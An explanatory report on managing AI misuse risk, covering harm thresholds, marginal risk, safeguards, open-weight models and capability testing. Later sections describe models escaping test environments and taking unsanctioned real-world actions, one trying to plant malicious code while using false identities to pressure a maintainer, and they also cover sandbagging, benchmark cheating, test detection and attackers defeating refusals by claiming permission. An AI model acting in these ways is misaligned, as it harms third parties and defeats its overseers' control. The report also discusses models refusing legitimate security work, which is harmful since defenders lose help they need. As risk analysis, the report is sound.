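Deciding where the zones begin is the hard part. The US aviation authority requires failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Murray and colleagues point out that AI developers' frameworks mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, not for the harm that follows. OpenAI, however, includes a figure of $100 billion in its definition of severe harm. Righetti values the 12,000 additional expected deaths a year at about that amount, so the scenario would qualify as severe. For harms to rights, such as discrimination or loss of privacy, Teichmann finds no numerical limits in the AI Act and thinks political and ethical judgement is needed.

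Under AI 800-1, a developer's tolerance for risk may reflect its legal duties, and the developer may revise its plans if it comes to expect larger benefits from the model. That flexibility is reasonable, but it can let a developer loosen a limit just when the limit would start to constrain it. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to developers' safety frameworks, reports that one developer changed its response to "high" risk from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" and disclosed the change in its log. The study also quotes xAI's criteria, which apply to each risk and to the overall risk, and include a margin of security. Checking the overall risk is sensible because risks that are acceptable individually can add up to an unacceptable total.

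A limit on average harm does not distinguish rare catastrophes from frequent small losses. A disaster that would cost €10 billion and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year causes an average loss of €10 million a year, the same as 12,500 annual frauds of €800 each. The company can count the frauds, compensate the victims and try a different safeguard next month. With the disaster, it will probably see nothing for years and then face a loss it cannot repair. It therefore makes more sense to give catastrophes a separate limit, on the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount. Murray and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may prefer such a figure, and that modelling extreme losses separately would probably improve accuracy, since experts find them hard to judge intuitively.

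Separate treatment also protects the victims of small harms. If a company ranked every scenario by its worst possible outcome, €800 frauds would never reach the top of the list, no matter how many pensioners lost money to them.

### The dispute over marginal risk

Estimating marginal risk keeps a company from blaming its product for dangers that already existed. In the fraud example, offenders were taking €400,000 a month before the assistant appeared, and withdrawing the assistant would not stop them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an earlier edition of the review by Bengio and colleagues, considers marginal risk important for keeping measures in proportion to the danger. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the same reasoning to models that anyone can download, and says that a model adds little risk if it only replicates cheap, accessible capabilities.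 But it finds that most current evaluations do not systematically compare models with what is already available.

The result depends heavily on what "without the model" means. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers do not consistently specify which baseline they use. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the 500 offenders could switch to a rival assistant and send 2,800 messages each with the same 0.12 percent success rate. Losses without the company's assistant would then be €1,344,000, and the assistant's marginal risk would fall from €1,040,000 to €96,000. The rival could make a similar calculation and also report a small margin, although AI had more than tripled the losses.

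Small increases in risk compound with each release. If ten releases each raise the existing risk by 10 percent, the total ends up at more than two and a half times the starting level. The *International AI Safety Report* compares this to boiling a frog, and recommends setting a stable limit on tolerable risk before measuring margins against it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that a provider can quickly withdraw a model it hosts, but nobody can effectively recall one that people have downloaded. A downloadable model therefore raises the baseline risk permanently.

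Some companies' policies allow them to reduce their safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* considers marginal risk a sensible measure in general but warns that using it to justify weaker safeguards could increase total risk.

The blog post *marginal risk is bs* rejects the whole concept of marginal risk, calling it an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. It compares an AI developer to a badly secured laboratory with a 1 percent chance each month of causing a pandemic. A comment on the post imagines three developers, each with an independent 80 percent chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one does so is 99.2 percent, and it would still be 96 percent if any one of them stopped. Each could therefore truthfully report a marginal risk of 3.2 percentage points, even though disaster is almost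 certain.

This is a good argument against using marginal risk alone to decide what is acceptable, but not against calculating it. The company behind the example assistant should keep the €400,000 as a fixed baseline and report a second margin against the tools offenders can use today. The first margin shows how much AI has added to the fraud, and the second shows how much of that the company could prevent on its own. If the second margin is small, the company has a reason to work with banks and other developers, but not to drop its safeguards.

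## Designing a system against the misuse foreseen

Article 9(5) of the AI Act sets an order of preference for dealing with the risks of a high-risk system that makes sense for other products too. In the European Commission's consolidated text, providers first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible. They then control the risks they cannot eliminate. Last, they give deployers information and, where appropriate, training, taking into account what deployers probably already know.

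To prevent the violent former partner from using the example assistant to find someone's new address, the company could design the search tool never to open websites that sell home addresses. It could reduce the remaining risk by screening for requests to locate a private person. It could also forbid stalking in its terms of service. Blocking the websites affects every user, whatever they intend. Screening works only when it detects the request, and the ban works only if the former partner reads and obeys it.

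### Why warnings and bans come last

A ban relies on people who want to do harm to obey it. A warning has a better chance with someone who means well, but that person still has to notice it, believe it and act on it at the right moment. Someone with chest pain at three in the morning is unlikely to look up the assistant's stated limits, and people soon skip a warning that appears beside every answer.

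Bans are still worth writing because they give a company grounds to close an account. The U.S. AI Safety Institute advises platforms that host models to combine terms of service with monitoring and reporting. Without these, a platform would not know which users to remove. Information works best when readers have their own reason to use it. For example, a travel agency that would lose customers by giving out wrong visa rules may well train its staff to check the rules.

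### How much anyone knows about safeguards

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* collects 2,206 proposed measures from 47 frameworks, but does not record which ones organisations use or how well they work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited evidence on how effective safeguards are across real-world uses, and wide variation in how much developers disclose.

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a review from August 2026, focuses on weapons and cyberattacks by people who do not work for a state. It groups five current practices into three levels. At the model level, developers filter training data and then train the model further. At the deployment level, they monitor use and control access. At the governance level, they evaluate a model before release to help decide whether to release it and which safeguards to use. The company behind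 the example assistant bought its model, so it has to rely mostly on the deployment practices.

Appendix B of NIST AI 800-1 lists similar measures and adds two outside the product: working with others on real-world protections, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stopping development if nothing else is enough. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that the measures vary widely in effectiveness and that some cost money or reduce transparency, researchers' access or users' privacy. It wants developers to have evidence that a safeguard works before they rely on it.

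### Filtering what a model learns

A developer can leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's examples are biological sequence data and known sexual images of children or of people who have not consented. Users cannot extract facts that the model never learned, however they word their prompts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports emerging research showing that such filtering can build strong safeguards into a system.

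But a filtered model can still produce the missing information if someone trains it further or supplies the material in a conversation, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use alignment techniques. The example assistant's web search could supply what the filter removed.

Filtering also takes the knowledge away from everyone, including vaccine researchers. Web-scale data is difficult to curate, and a developer who later finds the filter too broad may have to retrain the model from scratch. Filtering also doesn't help much against fraud, because a model that can write a payment reminder already has most of the abilities a fraudster wants.

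### Training a model to refuse

In refusal training, the developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, so that it learns to decline similar ones, though it keeps the ability to fulfil them. This training probably stops many casual attempts, such as one by a pupil who asks once and gives up.

A model has to judge a request largely by what the user writes. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) identifies this as a basic weakness, because a user can invent a legitimate purpose. Real attackers do this. According to Convective's *AI Guardrails Don't Need to Be Hacked, Just Asked Nicely*, the security research group Cisco Talos analysed prompts recovered from attackers' computers and found no sophisticated trickery. Most of the time, the attackers said they had permission, and the model complied.

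Making the model refuse more requests would stop some misusers, but it would also turn away honest people whose requests look the same. For example, a novelist, a nurse and a poisoner may all ask what dose of a drug is fatal. Companies that buy a model should also compare suppliers, because *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a set of tests by the research group FAR.AI, found that safeguards varied substantially in strength between providers and between kinds of misuse.

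### Limiting tools

Removing or narrowing a tool is often the best design measure available to a company that did not train its model. The example assistant cannot send messages, so a fraudster has to find another way to deliver them. A cap on near-identical requests would also narrow the writing tool. In the invented bank fraud figures, capping each offender at 1,000 messages a month, the number sent without the assistant, would cut the marginal risk from €1,040,000 to €80,000 a month.

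That holds only if offenders do not open more accounts, so the company would have to limit those too. A charity writing to 3,000 donors would hit the same cap. The company could raise it on request, which would delay the charity by a day or two and take some of the company's staff time.

### Screening requests and answers

A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, here harmful and harmless. It can block a request before the model answers, or an answer before the user sees it. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic wrote rules about permitted and forbidden content, generated artificial examples from them, and trained one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. The classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial attempts to get past the safeguards from 86 to 4.4 percent, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design that reviews how companies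 screen traffic. They also required 23.7 percent more computing and raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version that reads each answer together with the question. An answer that calls chemicals "food flavorings" may look harmless without the user's question. The new system refuses about 0.05 percent of real traffic. At that rate, if the example assistant handled a million exchanges a day, it would still refuse about 500 of them.

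Anthropic built and tested these classifiers to detect misuse related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few people have reason to discuss in detail. Fraud would be harder to classify because fraudulent messages can resemble legitimate ones, such as a bank's warning about a suspicious payment or a grandchild's request for money.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that 1 conversation in 10,000 is misuse, and that a detector catches 99 percent of misuse but also flags 1 percent of honest conversations. Among a million conversations, there are 100 cases of misuse, and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 honest conversations. Only 99 of its 10,098 flags are correct, or about 1 in 100. Honest conversations are so much more common than misuse that even a small error rate among them produces far more false flags than correct ones.

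If the company closed every account with a flagged conversation, it would ban about 100 honest users for each guilty one. It could instead send the flagged conversations to a slower, more expensive check. The table shows two possible error rates for this check on honest conversations, assuming it also catches 99 percent of the misuse it sees.

| Stage | Misuse | Honest | Share that is misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
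| All conversations | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| After the cheap check | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| After the costly check, if it wrongly flags 1% | 98 | 100 | 49% |
| After the costly check, if it wrongly flags 10% | 98 | 1,000 | 9% |

The 10 percent row may be closer to the truth. The honest conversations that set off the first check tend to look most like misuse, so they will probably be hard for the second check to classify too. The second check helps most when it uses different evidence, such as the rest of the conversation or a person's judgement.

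The system saves a lot of computing in either case. The second check reads about 1 percent of all conversations, so even if it uses 50 times as much computing per conversation as the first, it adds only about half to the first check's total. The first check can also flag more conversations, because a flag no longer means a refusal. In one version of the system by Cunningham and colleagues, it passed on about 10 percent of traffic. Their final version, whose first check reads the model's own internal activity, needed about one-fortieth of the computing of a single classifier that read everything. *Exstill* describes a similar arrangement that OpenAI uses against biological misuse, in which a fast classifier picks out the topic and a reasoning model decides whether the user may see the answer.

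If a second check examines only what a first check, which costs less to run, has flagged, it cannot catch misuse that the first one missed. A company should therefore set the first check to miss as little misuse as possible and use the second to weed out false alarms.

### Monitoring accounts and checking who users are

Looking at whole accounts gives a monitor more evidence than looking at single conversations. Suppose honest users have ten conversations each, each with an independent 1 percent chance of a false flag. Only about 1 honest account in 9,000 would collect three flags, while a fraudster whose ten conversations were all misuse almost certainly would. Real flags are not independent, however. A nurse who asks about overdoses every week will set off the same alarm every week, so a person should review the account before anyone closes it.

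The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* discusses Anthropic's threat report of September 2026, which describes several cases of biological research with possible harmful uses. Anthropic reports that it disrupted the activity in each case and strengthened its defences. This is good evidence that monitoring finds some misuse, but it doesn't show how many cases went unnoticed. Monitoring also reduces honest users' privacy, because a company that looks for patterns has to keep and sometimes read conversations about people's illnesses and families. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests scanning automatically first and involving people only to confirm, partly to protect privacy.

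Unlike refusal training, identity checks provide evidence about users beyond what they say about themselves. According to the Ukrainian news report *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (InternetUA, 2026), Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber give vetted security specialists models that refuse less often. OpenAI's program permits tasks such as finding software flaws, analysing malicious programs and checking fixes, but requires further approval for riskier work.

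The checks are a nuisance for the people they are meant to help. In *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), the engineer ./techtipsy describes asking Claude to find security problems in a product he was working on. Claude found one before a safeguard stopped the work. To apply for an exemption from the safeguard, he would have had to hand over identity documents, wait several business days and give up any exemption from data retention, with no guarantee of approval. For the example assistant, asking everyone for a passport would be disproportionate. The company could reserve checks for unusual requests, such as a request for a much higher message limit.

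### Releasing in stages

A company can open a risky feature to a small group, see what people do with it, and widen access if the safeguards hold. The example assistant's maker might give photo editing to a few thousand established accounts before offering it to everyone. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) records that the EU's Code of Practice also suggests limiting access to vetted users and expanding it gradually in light of monitoring. The drawback for honest users outside the chosen group is mostly delay. A small trial may also include no determined fraudsters, so a month without misuse is weak evidence that the safeguards work.

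The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests adding safeguards, narrowing the release or postponing it if the remaining risk is too high. It also recommends a margin of safety between the estimated risk and the real one, because attackers keep learning after release. The margin should be larger for severe or uncertain risks.

### Combining safeguards for the example assistant

No single safeguard is dependable, so developers combine several in the hope that one catches what another misses. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* calls this defence-in-depth, but reports that sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Three safeguards that each miss 10 percent of misuse would together miss only 0.1 percent if their failures were independent. Usually they aren't, because a false claim of permission, for example, may get a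 request past both the model and the classifier. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers now try to estimate the remaining risk from how their safeguards work together.

| Scenario | Design | Control or information | Honest users who may lose out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster writes as a bank | Cap near-identical requests | Screen for bank impersonation and review repeat accounts | Bank staff drafting real notices |
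| Fraudster poses as a relative | Stop search from compiling profiles of private people | Look for the same story across conversations | People tracing lost family |
| Pupil asks for a nude image of a classmate | Choose an image model that cannot make nudes | Screen every picture before the user sees it | Artists and medical illustrators |
| Former partner seeks an address | Block websites that sell addresses | Screen for attempts to locate someone | People looking for an old friend |
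| Shopper fakes damage | Put a hidden mark in edited pictures | Give shops a tool to read the mark | Users who want unmarked pictures |
| Website owner plants a fake helpline | Stop web pages from triggering other tools | Check numbers against official websites | Small charities missing from official lists |
| Someone with chest pain asks for advice | Put emergency advice first | Screen answers that discourage seeking care | People with harmless symptoms |
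| Teenager confides only in the assistant | Leave out features that encourage dependence | Offer crisis contacts and human help | Teenagers who want privacy |
| Employer ranks applicants | Disable scoring of applicants | Exclude the use in contracts and marketing | Employers who want only a summary |
| Travel agent skips the visa check | Show the official page beside the answer | Train agency staff | Agents in a hurry |

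Several of these measures give only partial protection. Altering a picture can remove its hidden marks, and a ban on nudes doesn't cover a humiliating picture of a clothed classmate. The image scenario still deserves the strongest design measure in the table, because the EU bans image tools that lack reasonable safeguards against it and the victim can't get the picture back once it has spread.

### When anyone can download the model

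An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers produced by training, can be downloaded, so anyone with suitable computers can run it privately and alter it. Screening, message caps, identity checks and account monitoring depend on a company controlling access to the model, so they don't apply when users run it themselves. The downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but people can remove it through further training or by editing the weights. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models on the hosting platform Hugging Face in July 2026 with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", meaning that someone had removed their safeguards.

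Filtering the training data holds up best against tampering, because it doesn't rely on a trained refusal that someone could remove. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering can build tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models. Someone with the missing material and enough computing power can still train the model on it, so filtering makes misuse harder but doesn't prevent it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute also mentions training methods that make safeguards harder to remove, and methods that try to make a finished model forget harmful information.

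The developer's most important choice comes before release, because nobody can recall a downloaded model. Before publishing the model, the developer can offer it through its own service and watch for misuse. Afterward, it can only ask for reports of misuse and press hosting platforms to take down altered copies. Stokel-Walker reports that Hugging Face removed one model marketed for cyberattacks, but many others remained. CFG's *Beyond the binary* therefore proposes tiers of openness, with wider release only after credible evidence that the developer can manage the risks.

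If the example assistant ran on an open-weight model, the company could still screen and monitor its own users. That would protect victims from fraudsters who use the assistant because it is convenient, but a fraudster with some technical skill could download the same model and avoid the company's checks.

### The dispute over refusing dual-use requests

Some of the sharpest complaints about AI safeguards come from people who defend computer networks. To find out whether a flaw is dangerous, they often have to write an attack that exploits it. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, told InternetUA that confirming the danger is almost impossible without trying to reproduce the flaw. But a criminal also wants a working attack, and may send an AI system the same request as a defender.

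An incident in July 2026 gave defenders their best example of a model refusing legitimate security work. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) recounts how OpenAI tested the hacking skills of an unreleased model with its safeguards off. The model broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, where it could get the answers to the test. When Hugging Face investigated, a leading commercial model refused to help, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026), so Hugging Face analysed the data with an open-weight Chinese model instead. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reports fears that American restrictions could drive more customers to Chinese rivals.

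Bianco (2026) argues in *The safety penalty* that such restrictions slow defenders during an attack, while the attackers work without any. Verification does not fully solve this. Vetted specialists complain that the same request may get a full answer one day and a refusal the next, and a check that takes several days does not help someone whose network is already under attack.

There is still a serious case for refusing. Judging by the Talos logs, attackers seem to lie about having permission, so a model that helped everyone who claimed to be a defender would also help attackers who made that claim. Refusing matters less where criminals can use an open-weight model that is nearly as good, but it still denies them some capability where the closed model is clearly better. It may also stop people who lack the skill or patience to run their own model.

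In cybersecurity, the defenders who object to blanket refusal have the stronger argument. Many people need the answers and can use them to repair flaws, and in the Hugging Face case a capable alternative was already available to download. Developers should verify defenders before an emergency, then honour that approval consistently. The case for refusal is stronger for biological weapons, because far fewer people need detailed instructions and a mistake could be irreversible. But a vaccine laboratory still needs a way to prove what it is, or the safeguard will obstruct people working on a cure.

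## Testing whether a model would help someone do harm

A capability test measures whether a model can do something that a misuse scenario requires, or help a person do it. The result helps a developer decide how strong its safeguards need to be. Testers often switch the safeguards off first, because a refusal would hide the ability they are looking for. They need separate tests to find out whether the safeguards hold against a determined attacker.

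### From a scenario to a test

Under Practice 4.1 of AI 800-1, developers test a model before release on the abilities that matter to their threat profiles. The example assistant could help the fraudster posing as a relative find family details, tell a believable story and answer the victim's doubts, so the company would test those three abilities.

Testers can't defraud a real person, so they need stand-in tasks. In Appendix C of the guidelines, the U.S. AI Safety Institute sorts such tasks by how they relate to the real misuse. The table applies these categories to the false-relative scam, with invented examples.

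| Relation to the misuse | Example | What the result can support |
|---|---|---|
| Close match | Reviewing conversations from accounts closed for this fraud | A fairly direct estimate of how much the assistant helps fraudsters |
| Safe version of the same task | Persuading volunteers, who have agreed to be deceived, to part with play money | The same, if people guard play money as carefully as their own |
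| One step of the task | Finding an invented family's details on test web pages | A poor result suggests that the assistant would fail at the whole task |
| Similar skill | Writing an appeal for an honest charity | A rough estimate only |
| Easier task | Keeping a simple story consistent for five messages | A poor result suggests that the real task is out of reach |

Developers run cheap automated tests first because these can rule out a danger. If a model plainly fails an easy version of the task, the developer may be able to stop there. If it succeeds, or the result is unclear, the developer pays for a more precise test. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends testing during training, after training, and again after the model is built into a product. Testing the product matters to the company behind the example assistant because its supplier may have tested the model without web search.

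Testers should also try to get the best performance a model can give, since attackers will do the same by rewording instructions, supplying tools and sometimes training the model further. Repeated attempts matter too. If a model succeeds at a task one time in ten, a tester who tries once will probably record a failure, but a criminal who makes ten independent attempts has a 65 percent chance of at least one success. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) showed in 2026 that the measured ability of AI agents, which are models that work through many steps with tools, changes when they are allowed to use more computing.

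A company may have two testers and a week, while a criminal group has months and its own records of what has fooled victims before. The U.S. AI Safety Institute asks developers to allow for such gaps when they interpret results, but gives no formula. One reasonable check is how much the score rises with effort. If a second week of work on the prompts raises the score as much as the first did, the testers have not reached the model's limit and should say so.

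The developer should record the tasks it used for each threat profile, the results, the method in enough detail for someone else to repeat it, and an analysis of how the tasks relate to the misuse. A reviewer should read that analysis first, because the scores mean little without it.

According to Appendix D, detailed threat profiles for chemical and biological weapons are mainly necessary for developers whose models may give malicious people abilities they can't already get. Other developers can usually compare their models with existing ones instead. The appendix also encourages developers to work with government agencies, which know more about real threats.

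### What a failure or a success proves

If a model can't find a security flaw in a few lines of code that testers wrote to be easy, that is evidence it would be little use against real software, because flaws in large working programs are harder to find. But a stand-in task can look easier than the real one when it isn't. For example, a model tested without web search may know nothing about a particular family, but a fraudster using the finished assistant could have it look the family up.

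For a low score to show inability, the model must also have tried to do the task. It may have refused, misread the instructions, or recognised the test and held back, which researchers call sandbagging. Any of these can produce the same score as inability, so testers have to read the transcripts. They also need to run enough attempts, because a model that succeeds 14 percent of the time still has about a 1 in 20 chance of failing 20 times in a row.

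Failure at one necessary step limits what the model can do alone. If it finds the family's details in only 5 percent of attempts, it can't complete the fraud by itself more often than that. But a person working with the model may get around the difficulty, for example by buying a list of families instead of having the model search for them.

When a model succeeds at a test task, testers have firm evidence that it can do at least that much, which *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls a lower bound. Testers can also predict the model's score on similar tasks from the same set, but it is much less clear how far the ability carries over to different tasks. Whether harm follows still depends on the other steps needed to cause it and on what the model adds to existing tools. But the developer can no longer argue that the model is too weak to help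 with the tested step, and has to rely on safeguards or on obstacles elsewhere.

### Getting automated tests right

Most tests that need few resources are automated benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that a program runs and scores. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the U.S. AI Safety Institute, released draft guidance on these benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST accepts that benchmarks cannot meet every objective but considers them particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

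*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a later guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the draft and covers some points in more detail. The network's members are nine countries and the European Union. Under the guide, testers define exactly what they are measuring before they start. "Helpfulness to fraudsters" is too vague to score, so the company could instead count how many of 100 messages a bank's fraud team would expect customers to believe.

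Testers then divide the tasks into separate sets. They might use two to five tasks to see how the model behaves, 70 to 80 percent to improve prompts and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30 percent only for the final score. The International Network calls mixing these sets one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this work. A tester who rewords a prompt until the model answers certain questions has partly fitted the prompt to those questions, so the score on them will probably overstate how well the model does on new ones.

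Testers should mark every model by the same rules, but they may prompt each one differently if they want to see its best performance. They should run each task several times and report the uncertainty. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, its true rate on such questions could plausibly be between about 50 and 70 percent. When another model does the marking, people should check a sample of its marks. Testers should also record whether safeguards were on and which provider ran the model, because the same model's abilities can differ materially between providers. The company behind the example assistant should test through the provider and settings its customers will use.

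A model may also do well because it saw the questions in training. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, initially for models that handle both images and text. Models can still cheat during a test when the questions are secret. NIST reports that CAISI searched its records of agent tests and found models that had come across solutions and others that had satisfied the scoring program without doing the task as intended. AISI found cheating in all of its tests of cyber abilities. CAISI suggests closing loopholes in the tasks and reviewing transcripts, with AI tools to help when there are too many to read.

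Models can also behave differently when they detect signs of a test. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in a closed test environment had identified AISI by name, despite the institute's initial countermeasures. If a model's output mentions that it is being tested, testers should report that with the score, but a model may also detect a test without mentioning it.

### Question sets, agent tasks and trials with people

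| | Question set | Long agent task | Controlled trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | The model answers fixed questions | The model works through many steps with tools | People attempt a task with or without the model |
| What success shows | The model can supply certain knowledge | The model can complete this task alone, in this environment | These people do better with this model |
| What remains unknown | Whether a person could put the answers to use | Whether it could do so against real defences | Whether other people, or the same people with more practice, would gain as much |
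| Common reason for a misleading result | The model has seen the questions | The model cheats or runs out of time | Too few people take part |

A model's high score on a question set can be hard to interpret. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test of practical virology problems on which the leading model outscored 94 percent of expert virologists. Experts wrote those questions in technical language, but a beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer.

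Agent tasks work well for testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, because much of the work in a real attack also takes place on computers. Testers can build a simulated network, often called a cyber range, and hide a piece of data in it. Scoring is simple because they only need to check whether the agent retrieved the data. But a simulated network may have no defenders watching it, and a pass-or-fail result doesn't show how far the agent got before failing.

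When a person does part of the work, a controlled trial gives the most direct evidence of whether a model helps. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group is more skilled, and the comparison group shows what people can do with only a search engine. Researchers call the difference between the groups' results uplift, but *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift study" as its main term because the phrase doesn't specify the design, the quantity measured or the direction of the effect. Interpreting a claim of "twofold uplift" requires knowing who took part, what the comparison group could use, and what doubled.

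### What trials with novices have found

The largest published trial in a physical biology laboratory found no clear benefit from language models. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. The language models ran without safety classifiers, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which group each result came from.

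Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). In the group with models, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent in the other group, but if the models made no difference, chance would produce a lead at least that large about 6 times in 100.

The trial leaves open the possibility that models help novices. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 40 percent with models and 19 percent without. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. After seeing this, the researchers pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have hindered people slightly or more than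 doubled their chance of success. People with models also tended to get further before stopping, and they were more likely than people without models to complete 21 of the 22 individual steps the researchers tracked.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as the worst case. Forty percent of the participants with models never showed one a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which are now well out of date. In other ways the trial may overstate the danger, because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the researchers simplified some tasks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board, but it had no authority over the design.

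Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect on computer-based tasks. They gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Ten of the novices alternated between working with and without models, and the other 47 worked only with them or only without them. Accuracy was about 5 percent without models and just over 17 percent with them.

The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95 percent range from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is a ratio of odds. An accuracy of 5 percent means odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18 percent, so accuracy rose roughly three and a half times. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares trials of this kind, repeats the number as an uplift in accuracy. A company that used it directly to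 calculate marginal risk would overstate the success rate.

The advantage disappeared on one of the eight sets, where people scored 53 percent with models and 58 percent without. Zhang and colleagues had given all the participants a scientific paper central to the problem, and they suspect that this removed most of the help a model could offer. The set had other faults, including instructions that accidentally left out a required section. Still, the result suggests that uplift depends on what the comparison group already has.

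Models working alone often beat novices who had models to help them. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49 percent and the assisted novices scored 25 percent. The novices in this trial were evidently not getting all the help the models could give, so people with more practice using models might gain more than they did.

Averaging the two trials would be a mistake. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that researchers should not directly compare estimates from written, computer-based and laboratory studies, and should measure finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately. It also recommends reporting results separately for different kinds of user. States already have experts, so a model may help them proportionally less than it helps a lone amateur, though even a modest improvement in a state's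 abilities could matter more. Neither trial tested trained scientists or organised groups.

Many trials are too small to support firm conclusions. In a November 2026 trial described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 20 people had five hours to write a plan for making a dangerous virus, using either an unreleased version of the model Beam or a rival, Kimi K3. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, and the developer concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. Comparing two models can show which helps more, but not how much either adds to an ordinary web search. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) finds that studies by several leading developers have had too few participants, lacked control groups, or used methods too inconsistent to compare.

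The company behind the example assistant could run a small fraud trial. Forty volunteers might write messages from an invented bank, half of them using the assistant, and a second group could judge which messages they would believe. The trial would indicate how much time the assistant saves and whether it makes messages more convincing. It could not directly measure the success rates in the earlier bank fraud calculation. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 0.1 to 0.12 percent at the usual level of statistical significance, the company would have to send messages to about 430,000 people in each group.

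### When the test itself does harm

Testers make a capability test more realistic by giving a model tools and internet access and removing its safeguards, but these changes also make an accident more likely. In July 2026, an OpenAI test reached Hugging Face's systems after the model broke out of its environment. That month, two other organisations disclosed or discovered incidents in which the models hadn't needed to break out.

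Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic explains that the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models online.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber challenge that the institute ran 122 times with seven models on two simulated networks. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, most of them in one sustained effort, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

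In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created false identities to press one of them to accept the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

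The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. The institute shut down every run within an hour of the alert. Nobody had set up monitoring of the agents as they worked. AISI later scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past tests for similar behaviour, iTnews reports.

Wrongly configured instructions explain part of what happened, because in some runs they led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended limits. But agents also took such actions in runs where they had the instructions they needed. Nobody had told them to avoid real people, because AISI had not thought this necessary for models trained to behave well. AISI still does not know how far the agent understood that its targets were real.

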